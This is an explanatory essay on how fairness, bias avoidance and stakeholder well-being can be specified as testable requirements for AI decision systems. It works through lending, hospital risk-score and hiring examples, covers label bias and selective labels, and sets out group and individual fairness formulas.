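# Fairness, bias avoidance and stakeholder well-being as design requirements for AI decision systems

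## Decision systems, their stakeholders, and what makes a requirement testable

Banks, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a bed, an interview or a visit from an inspector. A *decision system* is such a model plus the rule and the people that turn its output into a decision about a person. Professional bodies, standards organisations and governments want these systems to be fair, avoid bias and promote the *well-being* of the people they affect, meaning how good those people's lives are for them.

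In engineering, a *requirement* is a statement about a system definite enough that an outsider can examine the system and report whether it complies. An example is "The bridge shall carry a 40-tonne lorry." A statement like "The lending system shall be fair" is too vague for an outsider to test. Making fairness testable takes data, statistics, some moral philosophy and some law, and at several points somebody has to make a choice that calculation can't settle.

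### A lending system, taken apart

Suppose a bank offers personal loans of up to €10,000. For each applicant it has a row of *features*: income, existing debts, years in the current job and missed payments. A learning algorithm uses the features and known outcomes of past borrowers to fit a formula that links the two. The outcome is the *target*, written Y, and the bank has to define it. In this example, Y = 1 if the borrower gets through the first twelve months without a payment more than ninety days late, and Y = 0 otherwise. ("Repays" is shorthand for Y = 1 from here on.) For a new applicant, the formula produces a *score*, an estimate of the probability that Y = 1. The bank gives the loan to applicants who score at or above a *threshold*, say 0.80. It refuses the rest, or perhaps has a loan officer take a second look, in which case the officer is also part of the decision system.

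The 0.80 threshold comes from the bank's profits and losses, not from the model. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank €500 and a default costs it €2,000. The bank then expects to profit from lending to someone with repayment probability p when 500p > 2,000(1 − p), or p > 0.80. This calculation leaves out how a refusal affects the applicant.

Sorting 1,000 applicants by the system's decision and by what each applicant would have done gives a table of four cells, which statisticians call a *confusion matrix*. The numbers are invented.

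| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would not repay (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 630 true positives | 70 false positives |
| Refused | 120 false negatives | 180 true negatives |

The *base rate*, the share for whom the target is true, is 750 in 1,000, or 75%. The true positive rate, the share of would-be repayers who get a loan, is 630 of 750, or 84%. The false positive rate, the share of non-repayers who get one, is 70 of 250, or 28%. Lowering the threshold turns some false negatives into true positives and some true negatives into false positives.

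A real bank could not fill in this table. It learns what happened to the 700 people it lent to, but it knows only the total for the 300 it refused, so it cannot tell from its records that it wrongly turned away 120 of them.

To assess fairness, the bank draws the table separately for different groups, especially *protected groups*. Members of a protected group share a trait, such as sex or ethnicity, that is legally or morally suspect as a basis for unequal treatment. Most fairness formulas compare one group's table with another's.

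The table covers only applicants, but a *stakeholder* is anyone affected by the system. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) adopts a distinction from value sensitive design, a method developed in human–computer interaction research. Direct stakeholders interact with the technology, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without interacting with it. For the bank, applicants and loan officers are direct stakeholders, and an applicant's children and the brother who guarantees the loan are indirect ones.

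It can be hard to tell direct stakeholders from indirect ones. *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering* (Spiekermann, 2023) describes a university project that sent a year of applicants' motivation letters to an outside AI service, which returned a motivation score and a personality profile for each student. The project lead could find out almost nothing about how the service worked except that it was trained on Twitter data. Spiekermann counts the students as direct stakeholders and the admissions office as an indirect one. One could equally classify them the other way round, since the office would read the scores and the students never used the service. It matters more that a project identifies each stakeholder than how it classifies them.

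### The goals as the codes word them

The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (ACM, 2018) tells computing professionals to "be fair and take action not to discriminate". It also says they should contribute to human well-being, recognizing that "all people are stakeholders in computing", and give priority to the less advantaged when groups' interests conflict. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, call on developers to avoid "unfair bias" and state that AI systems "should benefit all human beings, including future generations". The first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), from the engineers' association IEEE, states that creators of such systems "shall adopt increased human well-being as a primary success criterion for development".

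Even with all of the bank's records, an auditor could not use these sentences to decide whether the bank passes or fails. If the records showed that 60% of women and 70% of men got loans, the auditor still could not decide, because the sentences don't specify which rates to compare or how large a gap counts. IEEE's wording is closer to testable, since "increased" implies a measurement before and after, but it doesn't specify whose well-being to measure, on what scale, or compared with what. If the European wording means that each person must gain from each system, any lender that ever refuses anyone is in breach. On a looser reading, it is hard to think of a lender that would be.

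ACM's drafters ran into this problem when they revised their 1992 code, which contained the words "be fair and take action not to discriminate". As they recounted in Communications of the ACM, some people worried that discrimination need not be unfair, since a bank discriminates between good and bad risks, so the first new draft said "discriminate unfairly". Critics thought this was worse because it could give a loophole to people who wanted to justify unfair discrimination. The 2018 code went back to the old wording.

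The codes can't fairly be blamed for this. ACM states that its code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and the European Commission's expert group followed its guidelines in July 2020 with a checklist meant to put them into practice. But the checklist is a self-assessment, so the developer both answers the questions and judges the answers.

### From a value to a requirement

The best-known tool for the missing step is the *values hierarchy*, which Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed in 2013. It has three basic levels. Values, such as privacy or fairness, are at the top, and design requirements are at the bottom. Between them are norms, which express what respecting a value means in a given setting. Translating a general value into norms, and then into requirements for a particular system, is called *specification*.

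Van de Poel distinguishes specification from an earlier step, *conceptualisation*, which settles what a value means in general. His example is privacy in a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, the app may collect more, but it needs an interface where users can decide who sees what and change their minds later. If privacy means that information flows only where people find it fitting (to the doctor, say, and not to the employer), the designers have to establish those norms first and then regulate the data streams to match. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report of a Van de Poel lecture, argues that conceptualisation deserves its own level in the diagram, which would then have four levels: value, conception,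 norm and requirement. Fairness particularly needs this level because much of the disagreement about it is over what fairness means.

In the lecture's main example, a henhouse, the value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirement is at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, with 40 cm of height over at least 65% of the area. An inspector can check this quickly with a tape measure.

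Lower levels cannot be deduced from higher ones. Getting from animal welfare to the number 450 takes knowledge of hens and a judgement about how much is enough, and another competent person might have arrived at 600. The levels connect more naturally upwards, by asking what a requirement is for. The answer should be the norm, and the norm should in turn serve the value. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) applies the scheme to AI and keeps the point that a lower level exists for the sake of a higher one but does not follow from it.

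If logic cannot certify a specification, its adequacy has to be judged by other criteria. A norm has to be an appropriate response to the value, so that following it honours that value, and it has to be sufficient, so that someone who follows it has done enough. A requirement has to be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and which actions achieve the aim. The henhouse requirement is specific, but its sufficiency can be challenged because 450 cm² is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4. Someone in the lecture audience asked whether a person who cared about animal welfare would design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel conceded that the question matters morally and that his approach does not cover it.

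Take "the lending system shall be fair" down the same stairs. The value is fairness. One conception of it is that people who would repay deserve the same chance of a loan whatever their sex. The norm for this bank is that it approves creditworthy women as often as creditworthy men. And the requirement might run:

> Among first-time applicants for personal loans of up to €10,000 whose applications the bank decides between 1 January and 30 June 2027, the true positive rates for women and for men shall differ by no more than 3 percentage points, as estimated on 31 August 2028.

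That requirement has a quantity, a population, a tolerance and a test date. The test date is late because the outcome takes twelve months to observe.

There remains the problem of the people the bank refuses. One remedy is to lend to a random one in ten of the applicants below the threshold and see what happens, with each of these test loans standing in for ten applicants. (The true positive rate still counts only those at or above the threshold as approved.) With invented figures again:

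| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| At or above the threshold | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| …of whom repaid | 5,400 | 6,300 |
| Test loans below the threshold | 400 | 300 |
| …of whom repaid | 200 | 150 |
| Estimated repayers below the threshold | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| True positive rate | 5,400 / 7,400 = 73.0% | 6,300 / 7,800 = 80.8% |

The gap is 7.8 points, with a sampling error of about two and a half points either way. The bank fails.

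The system fails this version of the requirement, but the result depends on how the bank defines fairness. If the bank had defined fairness as ignoring sex, the system could have passed by leaving sex out of the features, without any computation. If the bank had defined it as approving equal shares of women and men, the system would have failed by ten points. The tolerance of 3 points is also a choice, since the concept of fairness doesn't favor it over 1 or 5.

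### Four tests of a requirement

Four questions help to sort good requirements from bad ones.

1. Is it unambiguous? Two auditors with the same records should reach the same verdict.
2. Can it be checked? Somebody outside the team must be able to get the evidence, at a bearable cost and in time for the answer to matter.
3. Can it be met? There must be some system the team could build that satisfies it together with the other requirements.
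4. Does meeting it serve the value?

The lending requirement is fairly unambiguous, though it should specify how the bank records sex and what happens when the range of sampling error straddles the tolerance. It can be checked only because the bank made test loans. Had the bank made one in a hundred instead of one in ten, the sampling error would have been around eight points either way, too large to test a 3-point tolerance. The auditor doesn't need to inspect the inside of the model, however. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) makes this a principle. The lowest level of its hierarchy contains only requirements on a system's inputs and outputs, so an observer can check them even when the inside is opaque.

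If this is the only fairness requirement, the bank can meet it, for instance by using different thresholds for women and men, if the law allows that. The bank may not be able to meet a second one as well, because some pairs of fairness requirements are mathematically incompatible.

When a precise requirement fails a test, failure of the fourth is the hardest to notice. ACM's code booklet gives the example of a reading app that meets its requirement to enlarge the type for people with poor sight, but gives the instructions for doing so in a tiny font. The bank could similarly close the gap by turning away creditworthy men until their rate fell to 73%, which would fully meet the requirement without making any woman better off. Whether that counts as fair depends on the norm and the conception, and further measurement won't settle it.

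### When values conflict

The test loans are also hard to reconcile with promoting applicants' well-being. Of the 700 people who got one, 350 fell behind, so the bank learned how fairly it treats applicants partly by letting people take on debts they could not keep up with. The threshold creates the same conflict permanently, because lowering it helps people who would repay but hurts those who would not.

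Van de Poel distinguishes four ways of dealing with conflicts between values. The first is to *optimise*, which means putting the values on a common scale, as cost–benefit analysis does, and picking the option with the best total. Suppose the bank decides that a wrongful refusal harms the applicant by €300, and that a default harms the borrower by €1,000 on top of the bank's own loss. Lending is then worthwhile when 800p exceeds 3,000(1 − p), and the threshold barely moves, from 0.80 to 0.79. If the bank instead sets the harm of a wrongful refusal at €1,500, the threshold drops to 0.60. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the value given to that harm, which nobody knows how to look up.

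To *satisfice* is to set a minimum acceptable level for each value and accept any design that meets them all. The bank might require that the gap be at most 3 points and that at most 10% of approved borrowers fall behind on payments. This avoids having to compare the values on a common scale, but it doesn't help the bank choose among designs that pass, and there may be no design that does.

*Respecifying* means looking for a different set of specifications that do not clash, which may exist because a value allows several adequate ones. If the bank interprets protecting borrowers as capping repayments relative to income, rather than capping defaults, it can offer smaller loans to people it would have refused. Van de Poel requires the new specification to still respect the underlying value. This condition needs enforcing because the most convenient respecification is the one the existing system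 already satisfies.

Finally, designers can *innovate* by looking for a design in which the conflict does not arise. This is the most attractive of the four options, but the only one that nobody can guarantee in advance. Spiekermann gives the example of airport body scanners. Early models showed screening staff the passenger's naked body, and for a while better security seemed to require less privacy. Manufacturers then replaced the image with a stick figure. Passengers still had to stand with their hands up, until a competitor removed that requirement too. A bank's equivalent might be a small first loan that grows with each repayment, which would give doubtful applicants a chance and limit the damage if they fail to repay.

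Stakeholders can disagree about values even when the values themselves don't conflict. Van de Poel lists four things they may disagree about: whether a value is relevant, how much it weighs, how to conceive of it and how to specify it. In the 2018 lecture he suggested drawing each party's hierarchy and comparing them to find the level at which they actually disagree. Two people who disagree about the 3-point tolerance may turn out to hold different conceptions of fairness, in which case negotiating the number won't help.

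### The translation in practice

The fullest attempt to make this an engineering routine is *value-based engineering*, much of which IEEE standardised as IEEE 7000 in 2021. As Spiekermann describes it, the team first maps the system, its context and its outside partners. With stakeholders, it then imagines the system in use everywhere and asks what harms and benefits would follow, how users' character would be affected, and what duties the system might breach. Senior management ranks the values that emerge. The team studies the top ones in depth and writes "ethical value requirements" for each, still in words. It then identifies what could undermine each requirement and chooses a technical or organisational measure to counter each threat. These measures are the system requirements, and a value register records how they follow from each value.

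Spiekermann advises against starting from published lists of principles. She saw a military project team use the European checklist to look for privacy and well-being issues on a combat jet. They found hardly any, since neither was on the pilot's mind. In a trial with a Viennese telemedicine platform, stakeholders brought up 93 values, which the researchers grouped into 13 clusters. Across three case studies at her institute, conventional product planning covered four to seven values, while participants who used the ethical questions named 16 to 19 each, about ten of them risks. These results are decent evidence that people who look for values find them, but they don't yet show that the resulting systems treat anyone better.

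An outsider can audit the register, but it does not settle who should choose the values. In value-based engineering, the leadership ranks the values and should support only those it would want to be universal and would endorse in public. Van de Poel, however, denies that it is up to designers or their clients to define which moral values to pursue. He suggests collective deliberation, in which stakeholders' own stated values also come under scrutiny.

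Recent work suggests that the routine is still immature. *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, a 2025 conference paper by Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, describes an attempt to specify values for Aerial, an app that estimates the risk of a flare-up in patients with chronic lung disease and recommends actions ranging from breathing exercises to calling a doctor at once. Here too, the choice of threshold affects several groups, because doctors' surgeries fill up if the app advises calling too readily and patients suffer if it does so too late. The team found little step-by-step guidance in the literature on where the contents of a values hierarchy should come from, so they built their own procedure. A focus group of three health professionals and two patients supplied dilemmas, which the team wrote up as short scenarios, and workshop participants then identified values in them. The team piloted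 this workshop with three people from their own institute, which was enough to find problems in the procedure but not to show that it works.

Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, a workshop paper of June 2026, by analysing existing methods rather than observing their use. In their view, value sensitive design is good at drawing values out of people but lacks concrete mechanisms for turning them into properties of a system. They propose five requirements. One is that teams judge a system by how it behaves, using metrics that make explicit which interpretation of a value they measure. The lending line would satisfy that requirement. Their first requirement, that systems "should capture the diversity of stakeholder values across abstraction levels", specifies no quantity or tolerance, so the bank's auditor could not test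 a system against it any more than against "be fair".

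## Choosing what the system predicts and finding bias in the data

The lending requirement compares women and men who would repay, so the bank has to define repayment before applying it. The bank chose "no payment more than ninety days late within twelve months". It could have chosen repayment over the whole life of the loan, or profit, which might give a borrower who regularly pays late fees a higher score than one who never does. Any fairness formula that contains Y depends on this definition, so it can't be used to check whether the definition is a good one.

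Universities face the same choice when they model "student success", the running example in *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021). If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades will rank them lower than one that predicts second-year grades. A university that uses the first-year model for admissions will admit fewer minority students, but those students may benefit if the university uses it to decide who gets extra support.

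Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes how the British Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find welfare fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department's target was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, including honest mistakes. A system that mostly flagged people who struggle with forms could have the same true and false positive rates in every group on that target and still be bad at finding fraud.

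### Four things "bias" can mean

Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias neutrally, as systematic deviation from some norm or standard. Nobody can check whether a system meets a requirement to "avoid bias" until the requirement specifies the norm, and at least four norms are in use.

Statistical error is the easiest kind of bias to define precisely. If the bank's model gives some applicants a score of 0.80 and only 70% of them repay, it overestimates their repayment rate by ten percentage points. The bank avoids this bias if the share of applicants who repay stays within a stated distance of the score in each group and each score band.

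A sample can also be unrepresentative. A university that surveys students' needs at its counselling service will learn little about students who never go there. Developers can avoid this by defining the population the sample should represent and comparing the data with it, group by group. But matching the proportions may not be enough. If a group makes up 3% of a bank's applicants, a representative sample of 2,000 contains only 60 of them. That is probably too few to test anything, so the bank would do better to over-sample the group.

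Past prejudice can survive in the *labels*, the recorded values of Y that a model learns from. St George's Medical School withdrew an admissions algorithm that had learned from earlier admissions decisions to screen out women and ethnic minorities. More data of the same kind would not have corrected this. *Label bias* is systematic error in labels, whether or not prejudice caused it. The more labels record what people did or needed, rather than what someone decided about them, the less label bias they have. Showing that labels do record this usually requires evidence from outside the data set.

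Finally, people call a system biased when its decisions affect groups unequally without good reason. The inequality is easy to measure, but whether a reason is good is a moral question. A requirement can at most list the reasons that the parties accept in advance, such as an applicant's income in a loan decision.

A system can be free of one of these biases but heavily affected by another. The best-known example predicted its target with almost no statistical error.

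### Health spending as a stand-in for health

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They use commercial risk scores to help choose the patients, and the industry estimates that it applies such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

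The developer had left race out of the features. The target was a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and Black and White patients with the same score had nearly the same costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

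Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles to care such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. If a health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones, an accurate prediction of cost will understate how ill Black patients are.

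Two results of the study are easy to confuse. One comes from a simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No actual model produced that second figure. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different targets, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

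| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing only the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, but that matters mainly if the programme exists to save money rather than to help the sickest.

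The doctors who made most of the enrolment decisions did little to correct the score's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference well within chance. The manufacturer reproduced the finding of bias on its own data for 3.7 million patients, then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

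The improved target may still be biased. A chronic condition enters the records only once somebody diagnoses it, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that diagnoses, too, can reflect circumstances such as limited resources rather than disease. Moreover, the hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and it assumes that these are the sickest.

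The choice of features also matters when the target is faulty. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains why, using arrests, a common proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed district, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences there to collect the same number of arrests. The police are nevertheless more likely to arrest that person again. Adding the district to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime. The paper's rule is to leave out a feature if, holding the other features fixed, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

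Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied this rule to a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. With future cost as the target, a model without past costs and demographic features found more patients with three or more chronic diseases, and more Black patients, than a model with all the features, whatever the size of the programme. So a developer who has to use a poor target can still improve the system by leaving out some features. But the rule refers to the true outcome, which the developer usually can't observe. For crime, the researchers had to simulate it.

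### Outcomes nobody sees

Even with a good target, an organisation may learn the outcome only for some people, as the bank does. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem. Suppose a welfare office looks for overpayments in two districts:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigated | 500 | 100 |
| Overpayments found | 50 | 10 |
| Overpayments among the rest | unknown | unknown |

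Investigators find an overpayment in 10% of their cases in both districts, but this rate doesn't determine what share of all overpayments they catch. If the other claimants resemble the ones they investigated, the share is 50% in the North and 10% in the South. If the investigators in the South chose their cases well, and only 1% of the remaining 900 claimants have an overpayment, they caught 10 of 19 overpayments, or 53%. The records are consistent with any share from 1% to 100% in the South.

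Developers make this worse if they label everyone the office never investigated as having no overpayment. Overpayments then appear in 5% of northern claims and 1% of southern ones, only because investigators spent more time in the North. A model fitted to these labels would direct even more investigations to the North. Amsterdam's welfare screening model also learned from past investigations. The most reliable remedy is to investigate some people at random, as the bank did with its test loans, though this burdens people nobody suspects.

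### Deleting the protected trait

Removing race or sex from the features does not always prevent bias. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness". The hospital score satisfied it and still disadvantaged Black patients. One reason the approach fails is that other features carry the same information, as an address often does for race. Coston built a model to predict whether law school applicants' first-year grades would be above the median, using only their admission test marks and undergraduate grades. Its scores had a correlation of 0.22 with that outcome and 0.39 with being white. Their correlation with gender was practically zero, so the size of the problem depends on the trait.

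Developers can go further and reduce the influence of the features that correlate most with a protected trait. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this is the most common way of reducing bias in algorithmic hiring, and it appeals to developers because it fits laws against basing decisions on protected traits. But many features correlate with race or sex to some degree, and Kusner and Loftus point out that a developer may have to choose between removing all the data and keeping biased data. To avoid that choice, the developer needs a way to tell which features are proxies for the protected trait.

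It is an open question when a correlated trait counts as a proxy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* devotes a section to it. The usual view treats a person's sex and a career break to raise children as separate facts, with sex among the causes of the break. This lets us ask how the bank would have scored the same applicant if only their sex had been different. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject this view in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If the expectation that women look after children is one of these, there is no "sex on its own" left once we subtract it and everything like it. A lender who penalises career breaks is then acting on part of what being a woman currently involves, rather than using a stand-in for sex. Whether that is wrong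 is a moral question that can't be settled with a causal diagram.

Naftali Weinberger replies in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022) that many experiments on discrimination don't need to change anybody's race. They change a signal of race, such as the name on a CV, and record whether employers respond differently. Whether the signal affects employers' responses is an ordinary causal question that can be answered without settling what race is. Weinberger seems right about these experiments, but they only detect discrimination that works through the signal. Changing the names on the hospital's files would not have revealed the bias, because it came from how much care patients had received.

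An auditor can therefore check a requirement that a score must not change when the applicant's name changes. But an auditor cannot check "The score shall use no proxies for sex" without a list of proxies, and people on different sides of this dispute would provide different lists.

### A hiring model that only looked fair

An *audit study* sends employers fictitious applications that are comparable except for a protected trait. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from a large audit study of age discrimination, in which researchers had sent 40,208 CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Callback rates were 18% lower for applicants aged about 50 than for those aged about 30, and 35% lower for those aged about 65. Because the CVs were comparable, the shortfall measures label bias. Ordinary hiring records can't be used to measure it this way,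 because older and younger applicants may differ in other ways.

The researchers trained models to predict callbacks, as an employer might to automate its past decisions. They then tried a common repair, deleting older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They measured fairness by the gap in false positive rates, meaning how much more often a model selected younger applicants labelled "no callback" than older applicants with the same label. For a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, the gap was 3.8 percentage points in favour of the young before the repair. Afterwards it was 3.1 points in favour of the old, so the repair seemed, if anything, to have gone too far.

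But this test treats the employers' decisions as the right answers, including rejections based on age. So Sariola and colleagues repaired the test labels as well. They estimated how much being young had raised each applicant's chance of a callback, and used the estimates to switch labels until both groups had equal callback rates. Measured against these labels, the same random forest favoured the young by 4.2 points, and a neural network favoured them by 9.5. When they repaired the training labels this way too, the random forest's gap fell to 1.7 points.

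An auditor with ordinary hiring records would have seen only the reassuring figure. The true size of the gap is less certain. The applicants were fictitious, so nobody knows who would have done the job well. The last result is also somewhat too favorable, because the same method produced both the training and test labels. As printed, the procedure gives callbacks to the older applicants whose age seems to have mattered least, when one would expect it to choose those whose age mattered most, though this may be a misprint. The models could also hardly predict callbacks. Given one applicant with a callback and one without, the random forest ranked them correctly about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

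### What a data requirement can state

The comparison that exposed the hospital score translates directly into a requirement:

> Within each tenth of patients by score, the average number of active chronic conditions in 2027 shall differ by no more than 0.3 between Black and White patients, in a test sample that the developer did not use for training.

The original score would very likely fail, given its gap of 1.0 at the programme's threshold. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) instead requires a judgement about whether the target is "an appropriate proxy" for patients' outcomes or needs, and two competent auditors could disagree. The numerical version avoids this disagreement by naming a second measure of need in advance. Somebody still has to choose that measure, and it should not share the target's faults.

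A requirement can also specify which population the data must represent, how many test cases each group needs, what share of cases the organisation must select at random, and who or what produced the labels. Checking several of these requires records of race, sex or age, which the law may restrict.

Coston proposes a test for whether a score predicts a protected trait better than its intended target. The auditor lists outcomes that the score may legitimately predict, such as law school grades and passing the bar exam, and one that it should not predict, such as race. The auditor then rescales the score separately for each outcome and compares the prediction errors. The score passes if it predicts the legitimate outcomes significantly better than the protected trait. The law school model passed for gender but not for race. A version that Coston had trained to conceal race also did not pass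 for race.

Coston treats a failure as inconclusive, and there is another reason to do so here. White students made up 93% of the data. Ignoring the score and giving every student a 93% chance of being white produces an average squared error of 0.065, while giving every student a 50% chance of above-median grades produces 0.25. A score with no information about race would therefore still fail unless it predicted grades almost perfectly. An auditor would do better to use a measure that base rates don't affect, such as how often the score ranks a random white student above a random non-white one, and compare that with how often it ranks a student with above-median grades above one without.

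## Writing fairness as a formula

A bank that has defined its target and trusts its data still has to decide which numbers to compare between groups. Researchers have proposed many comparisons, and the same lending system can pass one and fail another.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 600 in A and 400 in B would repay. In both groups, the system approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. We assume here that we know whether each applicant would repay, which a real bank would not.

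| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay, refused | 120 | 80 |
| Would not repay, approved | 80 | 120 |
| Would not repay, refused | 320 | 480 |
| All approved | 560 | 440 |

In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, D = 1 means the bank approves the loan, and Y = 1 means the applicant would repay. The vertical bar means "among", so P(D = 1 | G = A) is the approval rate among applicants in group A.

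### Comparing group averages

Members of B may complain that the bank approves fewer of them. The criterion that matches this complaint is *equal selection rates*, also known as independence or demographic parity:

> P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The system approves 56% of A and 44% of B, so it fails. The ratio of the two rates is 0.786, just below the 0.8 that American employment law uses as a rule of thumb.

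Because Y does not appear in this formula, the bank could satisfy it by approving 560 members of B at random, of whom only about 224 would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They also object that a system that predicted repayment perfectly would fail the formula, since it would approve 60% of A and 40% of B. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe a malicious version, in which a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to build a case against selecting more members of that group.

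Hardt, Price and Srebro propose *equal error rates* instead, which they call equalised odds and others call separation:

> P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

For y = 1, the formula compares true positive rates, which are 480/600 and 320/400, or 80% in both groups. For y = 0, it compares false positive rates, which are 80/400 and 120/600, or 20% in both. The system passes, so creditworthy members of A and B had the same chance of approval. Hardt and colleagues call the y = 1 condition alone *equal opportunity*. The bank's requirement that the gap between women and men be at most 3 points was of this kind.

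*Predictive parity* starts from the people the bank approved:

> P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Of the approved applicants, 85.7% repay in A (480 of 560) and 72.7% in B (320 of 440), so the system fails. A refused member of A might complain that the bank is more lenient towards B. To see whether that is true, we need the scores behind the decisions. These would produce the table above if the bank approved everyone who scored at least 0.5:

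| Score | Applicants in A | …who would repay | Applicants in B | …who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 250 | 225 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 190 | 95 |
| 0.3 | 380 | 114 | 120 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 440 | 44 |

The bank holds both groups to the same threshold. A smaller share of B's approved applicants repay because more of them only just reached the threshold. Chouldechova (2017) makes the general point in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given threshold.

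These scores satisfy *calibration within groups*, where S is the score:

> P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

This criterion addresses the complaint that the same score means different things for different groups. When it is met, half of the applicants who score 0.5 would repay, whichever group they belong to. Without the final "= s", the formula expresses *sufficiency*, which allows a score to be wrong as long as it is equally wrong in both groups.

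If the bank raises its threshold to 0.9, exactly 90% of approved applicants in each group repay, and the system now satisfies predictive parity. But the true positive rates become 75% in A and 56% in B, so the error rates are no longer equal. A requirement therefore has to specify whether it applies to the decisions at one threshold or to the score at every threshold.

A group may also complain that too many of its members suffer from the system's mistakes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined Amsterdam's welfare model, describes false positives as the share of people the model wrongly predicts to have done something wrong. In lending, the counterpart of a wrongly flagged person is someone the bank wrongly refuses, and the criterion of an *equal share of wrongly flagged people* becomes:

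> P(D = 0 and Y = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 0 and Y = 1 | G = B)

The system wrongly refuses 12% of A and 8% of B, so it fails, and this time A is worse off. But a requirement worded only as "the share of people wrongly refused" could also mean the share among people who would repay, which is 20% in both groups, or the share among people the bank refused, which is 27.3% in A and 14.3% in B.

Technical names can be ambiguous too. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, whereas Hardt and colleagues use it to mean equal true positive rates. Chouldechova uses "calibration" for the weaker condition, which omits "= s". Giving the formula in a requirement is safer than giving the name.

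These criteria depend only on the outcome, the group and the decision or score. This makes them relatively easy to check, but Hardt and colleagues prove that no such criterion can distinguish between certain situations that most people would judge differently. For example, the table would be the same whether the bank refused 80 creditworthy members of B by lottery or because of their surnames.

### Treating similar people similarly

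Dwork and colleagues formalise the idea that similar people should get similar outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, their condition for any two applicants i and j is:

> |p(i) − p(j)| ≤ d(i, j)

Here p(i) is the probability that the system approves applicant i, and d(i, j) is the distance between applicants i and j, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much they differ for the purpose of the decision. Under this condition, called *individual fairness*, two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may differ by at most five percentage points in their chances of a loan.

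An ordinary threshold violates this condition because an applicant just above it is certain to get a loan, while a nearly identical applicant just below it has no chance. To comply, the bank would have to decide borderline cases partly by lottery, with the chance of approval rising gradually with the score. It could also give everyone the same chance, which always satisfies the condition but is useless to the bank.

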